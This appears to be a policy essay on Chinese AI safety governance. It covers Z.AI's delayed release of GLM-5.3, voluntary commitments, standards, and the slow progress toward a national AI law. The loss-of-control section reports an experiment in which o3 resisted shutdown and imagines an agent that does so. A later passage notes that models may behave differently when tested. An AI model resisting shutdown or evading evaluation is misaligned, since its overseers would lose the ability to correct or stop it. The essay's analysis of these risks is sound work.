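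The card describes this cyber capability as emergent and as having "developed faster than we expected". Yet Axios reports that Z.AI had trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. Z.AI may have been surprised by how fast the capability improved, but it had set out to improve it. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, so all the gains came from later training. This supports the companion's advice to repeat safety tests whenever the training method changes, even if the base model stays the same.

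A delay can give defenders time to repair weaknesses before attackers have the same tool, but Z.AI acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used GLM-5.3 once the weights were public. Z.AI published a record of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, has already used an open model, GLM-5.2, to investigate a break-in after the safeguards on American models blocked its requests.

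Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had previously cited safety in public as a reason for delaying the release of weights. Wagner's employer wrote the companion with Z.AI, so he is not disinterested, but his claim is specific enough that a single earlier case would disprove it. Z.AI still released the weights of a related model within the same fortnight, as TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026) reports.

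The companion came out about three months after the release, so the release is not evidence that Z.AI was following it. Tse and colleagues cite Z.AI's release as an example of staged release but do not say which zone the model was in or which yellow line it had crossed. They recommend publishing evaluation data with the weights. The model card gives detailed capability scores but no results from the safety evaluations that preceded the release.

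### Who has adopted the framework?

Neither Shanghai AI Lab nor Concordia AI can require a company to use the Risk Framework. The clearest user is the lab itself. Its tests of other developers' models are useful independent evidence, but they don't show that those developers have adopted the framework. The Tsinghua University page of Zhou Bowen, the lab's director, lists the report under Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) and says that international AI safety institutions have adopted it, but doesn't name any.

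A stronger sign of adoption would be a frontier safety policy, in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model reaches them. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, listed twelve such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The list includes policies from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates, but none from a Chinese developer. It predates GLM-5.3, so Z.AI, DeepSeek or Alibaba may have published a policy later in 2026.

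In October 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter reported other steps by Chinese companies: ByteDance had a new safety department, and Moonshot AI was curbing cyber offence in its Kimi models. Such steps may reduce risk, but outsiders cannot learn from them in advance what would lead a company to stop a release.

Z.AI has come closest. Three of its staff helped write the companion, and the company had already delayed a release on safety grounds. Z.AI had also promised in Seoul to publish thresholds for intolerable risk. The companion does not fulfil that promise, because it makes recommendations for developers in general and contains no pledge by Z.AI about its own models. Z.AI could turn the companion into a policy by naming the capabilities it will test for, publishing its thresholds and stating that it will withhold the weights of any model that crosses them.

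## Do voluntary measures complement standards and law, or displace them?

In China, voluntary measures largely repeat the rules on ordinary testing before release, but on loss of control there is almost nothing else. There is little sign that they have held back legislation. A voluntary text can relate to standards and law in four ways, and each would leave different evidence:

- Officials turn it into a standard or rule. A later standard would take over its requirements, and the same people would probably have worked on both.
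- It covers a risk that the rules omit. A company could then break its promise without breaking any rule.
- It repeats what the rules already require. A company that passed its official assessment would have kept the promise without further effort.
- It becomes a reason not to legislate. Officials, companies or scholars would cite it when arguing for delay.

### Testing before release

A company that wants to offer a new chatbot to the Chinese public must register the model and pass a security assessment under the Interim Measures. According to Zhang and colleagues, the recommended standard GB/T 45654-2025 sets out two steps for this. The company first documents that its training data and data labelling followed the rules and that it has a sound plan for monitoring the service. The model must then pass tests for 31 security risks, some with numerical thresholds. Under the Commitments, companies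 promise to red-team their models before release.

The promise adds little in this case, because a company that has passed the assessment has already tested its model against pass marks, which the Commitments lack. But the promise is broader than the assessment in two ways. It applies before every update, and it covers models sold only to businesses as well as services for the public.

The dates also make it unlikely that the Commitments led to the standard. TC260 had released a draft in February 2024, ten months before the companies signed. According to Zhang and colleagues, TC260 told developers in that draft to pay close attention to long-term risks, including AI that copies itself, writes malware or helps make biological or chemical weapons. TC260 left catastrophic misuse and loss of control out of the final standard in April 2025, and the Risk Framework covered them three months later.

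### Loss of control

Now suppose the company has built an agent that sometimes resists being shut down. CAICT cites a Palisade Research experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model refused to shut down in 7 of 100 tests.

Under the Risk Framework, the company would suspend development or release of the agent if the agent fell in the red zone for loss of control. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework describes similar behaviour and recommends circuit breakers, but companies are free to ignore it. The security assessment under the Interim Measures has no category for resisting shutdown, so the agent could pass if its answers were acceptable.

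Some Chinese scholars see a firmer legal basis. Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argues in *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (Legal Daily, 2026) that the AI provisions added to the Cybersecurity Law already provide solid legal grounds for keeping AI reliable and controllable. Regulators can build on these provisions, but they place no new duty on developers, so the company would not breach them by releasing its agent.

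TC260's emergency response guidelines for generative AI, issued in September 2025, are also guidance, but they are more practical. They sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommend automatic, real-time monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs.

The state can still act quickly without a specific duty on developers. In early 2026, Chinese technology companies and local governments began using OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. The national computer emergency response centre warned that it might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important business data. Zhang and colleagues report that central regulators restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies, citing data security. The AIIA gave other organisations non-binding advice to monitor the agent for abnormal behaviour and shut down any risks they found.

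The texts that address loss of control by AI developers' systems are almost all non-binding, although one comes from the state's own standards committee. Developers do less in practice than these texts call for. Zhang and colleagues cite a Concordia AI survey in which only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results from risk evaluations.

### From promises to standards

CAICT, which drafted the Commitments, now leads work on an industry standard for companies' ability to manage the risks of AI systems. This is the clearest sign that a promise may become a standard. According to CAICT, the standard will set requirements for organisation, procedures and risk control throughout a system's life. The first of the Commitments deals with much the same subjects, and the standard could turn that commitment's vague wording into requirements that an assessor can check.

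The resemblance does not prove that one came from the other, because CAICT also cites international and American frameworks that call for this kind of risk management, and they may have been the model. An industry standard would also be voluntary in China, and this one would come from MIIT's side of government, so the CAC would not have to use it when deciding whether a service may launch.

The MIIT-led National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre is also building a new safety benchmark, and began recruiting companies and experts to help create it in July 2026 (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). The centre said existing frameworks were inadequate and that industry needed a standard testing platform to support compliance. The benchmark is to cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in GB/T 45654-2025.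 Its six dimensions are content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness.

Those dimensions do not include loss of control, but the AIIA's own benchmark, which CAICT runs with more than 30 organisations, has had a separate dimension for frontier risks since its second version. The voluntary benchmark is therefore broader than the newer state-led one, which seems designed mainly to help companies meet existing requirements.

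TC260 has a more promising route to a standard on frontier risks. In September 2025, it began work on a formal standard for grading risks, which builds on a scheme that considers how intelligent an AI system is, what it is used for and how widely. Sheehan and Singer call this scheme high-level and somewhat bureaucratic. Still, a regulator that grades systems by intelligence could apply stricter rules to the most capable ones. To do what the Risk Framework does, TC260 would also have to specify which dangerous capabilities to test for and what result should stop a release.

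Many of the same organisations work on both the voluntary and the official texts. Alibaba and Huawei, for example, signed the Commitments and also contributed to version 2.0 of TC260's framework. This overlap can help good practices move quickly from one document to another, but it also gives companies a chance to keep expensive requirements out of both.

### Where a national AI law stands

China still had no dedicated national AI law on 4 November 2026, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). The State Council, China's cabinet, had indicated in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 that such a law was being drafted. The legal publisher Chambers says the plans later shifted from a comprehensive, standalone law towards legislation on AI's healthy development.

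Officials became more definite about AI legislation during 2026. In March, Zhao Leji, head of the national legislature's Standing Committee, promised more research on it, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research, road traffic revisions* (2026). In May, the State Council used its annual plan to call for faster work on a comprehensive law for the healthy development of AI. The Standing Committee was more cautious in its own plan, telling the bodies concerned to carry out research and drafting but leaving open when lawmakers would consider a bill.

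The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning body, then promised in July to speed up the AI law, as TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* (2026) reported. On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng, a deputy department head at the commission, repeated the promise and added that China would create safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI. But three days later the Standing Committee ended its session without passing an AI law. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) lists new laws on subjects including corruption and Antarctica, and the ratification of an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization.

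Lawmakers are regulating AI one field at a time. A draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law has a chapter on autonomous vehicles, according to Xinhua's *China mulls road safety law revisions, law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Local legislatures are also writing their own AI laws, which Outlook magazine's *AI立法地方探路* (2026) describes as exploratory steps toward more forward-looking safety regulation.

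The officials and scholars who publicly explain this slow pace do not cite industry commitments as a reason. Zhi, who favours waiting, argues that targeted rules have worked well so far, that AI's uses differ too much between industries for one law to be precise, and that court cases and local experiments will provide useful lessons. Zhi would judge when to legislate by how well lawmakers understand the technology, its uses and the existing rules.

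Sheehan and Singer come closest to finding displacement. They read TC260's framework as a sign that Chinese policy experts hope standards and model evaluations will make burdensome new regulation unnecessary. But that hope concerns standards and tests, not company promises. Companies may argue in private that their promises make new regulation unnecessary, but if this had persuaded lawmakers, AI legislation should have become a lower priority after December 2024. Instead, officials promised to speed it up.

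### Does the threat of a law make promises work?

The political scientists Adrienne Héritier and Sandra Eckert argued in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (2008), a study of European industry, that self-regulation works when the state credibly threatens to legislate. Companies then have a reason to solve the problem themselves, because if they fail, the state would pass a law they might like less.

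The Chinese state can credibly threaten developers with regulation. It introduced binding rules on generative AI in 2023 and restricted OpenClaw within months of its spread. But a general power to regulate is different from a threat tied to a particular promise, and no official is known to have told developers to publish thresholds for dangerous capabilities or face a law requiring them. Repeated delays to the AI law would also make such a threat less convincing.

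If Héritier and Eckert are right, Chinese companies are likely to work hardest on the risks that regulators already check, such as harmful content, and do less about catastrophic risks. This is roughly what has happened. Most signatories of the Commitments described their safety practices in 2025, but few developers published risk evaluations, and no leading developer is known to have a frontier safety policy.

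Z.AI's delay in releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 is a counterexample, because the company acted without any known threat of legislation. Concern about its reputation or the model's hacking ability may have been enough. But one two-week delay is weak evidence that companies would give up an important product without pressure from the state.

### Proposals for change

Zhang and colleagues want regulators to add two conditions for registering a generative AI model. The developer would have to adopt a frontier safety policy, and the model would have to pass tests for dangerous capabilities. At a minimum, the policy would name several capability thresholds that the current model has not reached and the safeguards the company would add at each. Regulators could set the thresholds themselves or let companies choose their own. For the tests, developers could run Shanghai AI Lab's evaluations and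 report the results.

This plan would use an existing checkpoint, so it would not have to wait for a new law. It would also make promises harder to abandon. Zhang and colleagues give the example of Anthropic, which in February 2026 dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing collective action problems. A company has little reason to stop alone if it expects its rivals to continue. A rule for all developers would remove much of that problem within China, though not between countries.

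The best objection to a legal duty is that it would not improve the tests. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that companies could still underreport problems, that official requirements could become rigid, and that capability tests may miss unforeseen dangers. In its own tests, Shanghai AI Lab could not place most models clearly below the yellow line for biology and chemistry, so regulators would struggle to set a fair pass mark in those fields. The proposal would also not cover models that a company uses only in-house, unless regulators added a checkpoint before internal use.

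In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong Ting of Tsinghua University (2026) calls for third parties to run replicable tests before release, checking for skills such as writing attack code and deceiving people. After release, systems would keep records of their actions that nobody could secretly alter. Cryptography could let outsiders confirm these records without seeing a model's weights or data. These measures would address the main weakness of the Commitments, that the public has to take companies at their word.

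However, Dong's argument is mainly about trust between China and the United States, and is not a proposal for a Chinese law. Dong also accepts that the methods are immature, that models may behave differently when they recognise a test, and that people will still disagree about where to draw red lines. Verification also needs a regulator or a contract that gives someone the power to demand the evidence and act on it. Otherwise, companies could decline to be verified.

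Several scholars favour a statute. In October 2026, Zhejiang University's law school and partner institutes published a draft AI law. According to Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉* (2026), the draft protects users' rights but also responds to companies' complaints about duplicated compliance, too many procedures before launch and the burden on small firms. Zhang and colleagues describe an article in *Science*, with co-authors from DeepSeek and Alibaba, that calls for a consolidated law to make the rules clearer and more consistent. Companies may therefore want a law for their own reasons, which weakens the idea that they make voluntary commitments only to avoid one.

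Zhi warns that a statute could also be too general. Xue Lan, who chairs China's national AI governance expert committee, and two co-authors make a related case for "agile governance", arguing that bureaucratic regulators struggle to keep up with rapid technological change. Flexible rules can respond faster to a new product. But China's targeted rules have so far followed the government's concern with content, and the next one may not deal with loss of control.

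The two sides are closer than they may seem. China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) also reports that Zhi would eventually raise the rules on registration, transparency and security assessment to a higher level of law. Dai Xin, deputy dean of Peking University's law school, wants a framework law that sets safety limits and divides responsibilities but leaves room for experiment. Zhang and colleagues' requirements could fit either arrangement, because regulators could introduce them now and lawmakers could strengthen them later.

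### Company practice in foreign law

Europe and the United States show how voluntary practice can become part of the law. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers of the riskiest models can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that do not sign must show equivalent compliance another way. The code commits signatories to a safety framework with capability tiers, at least one of which no current model has reached.

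California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks. They must report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and they face penalties of up to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has nearly identical requirements. It allows 72 hours for reporting incidents, but penalties for repeat violations can reach $3 million.

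China could not simply copy this path. Anthropic published the first frontier safety policy in 2023, and Zhang and colleagues count twelve companies with such policies by December 2025. Western lawmakers therefore had an existing practice to write into law. Chinese regulators can draw on the Risk Framework, but there is no comparable practice among Chinese developers. The European code also depends on a comprehensive AI law, which China lacks.

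Enforcement would also differ. In California, outsiders can compare a company's conduct with its published framework. Under Zhang and colleagues' proposal, a Chinese company would keep the policy with its registration records, and the public might never see it. But Chinese regulators can refuse to let a service launch, which is a stronger check than SB 53's publication requirement.

A recent Chinese draft would loosely connect company practice to legal liability. On 26 November 2026, the National Data Administration asked for comments on the draft, which would require AI companies to take reasonable and necessary measures to prevent illegal or harmful output. According to 第一财经's *国家数据局征求意见* (2026), a company that has followed the law and taken such measures could cite this as grounds for reduced or no liability. If officials accepted safety tests under the Commitments as evidence, companies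 would benefit legally from keeping their promises, but would need to keep proof of the tests. However, the draft covers model output, such as content that violates privacy or copyright, and would give a company little reason to check whether its agent resists shutdown.
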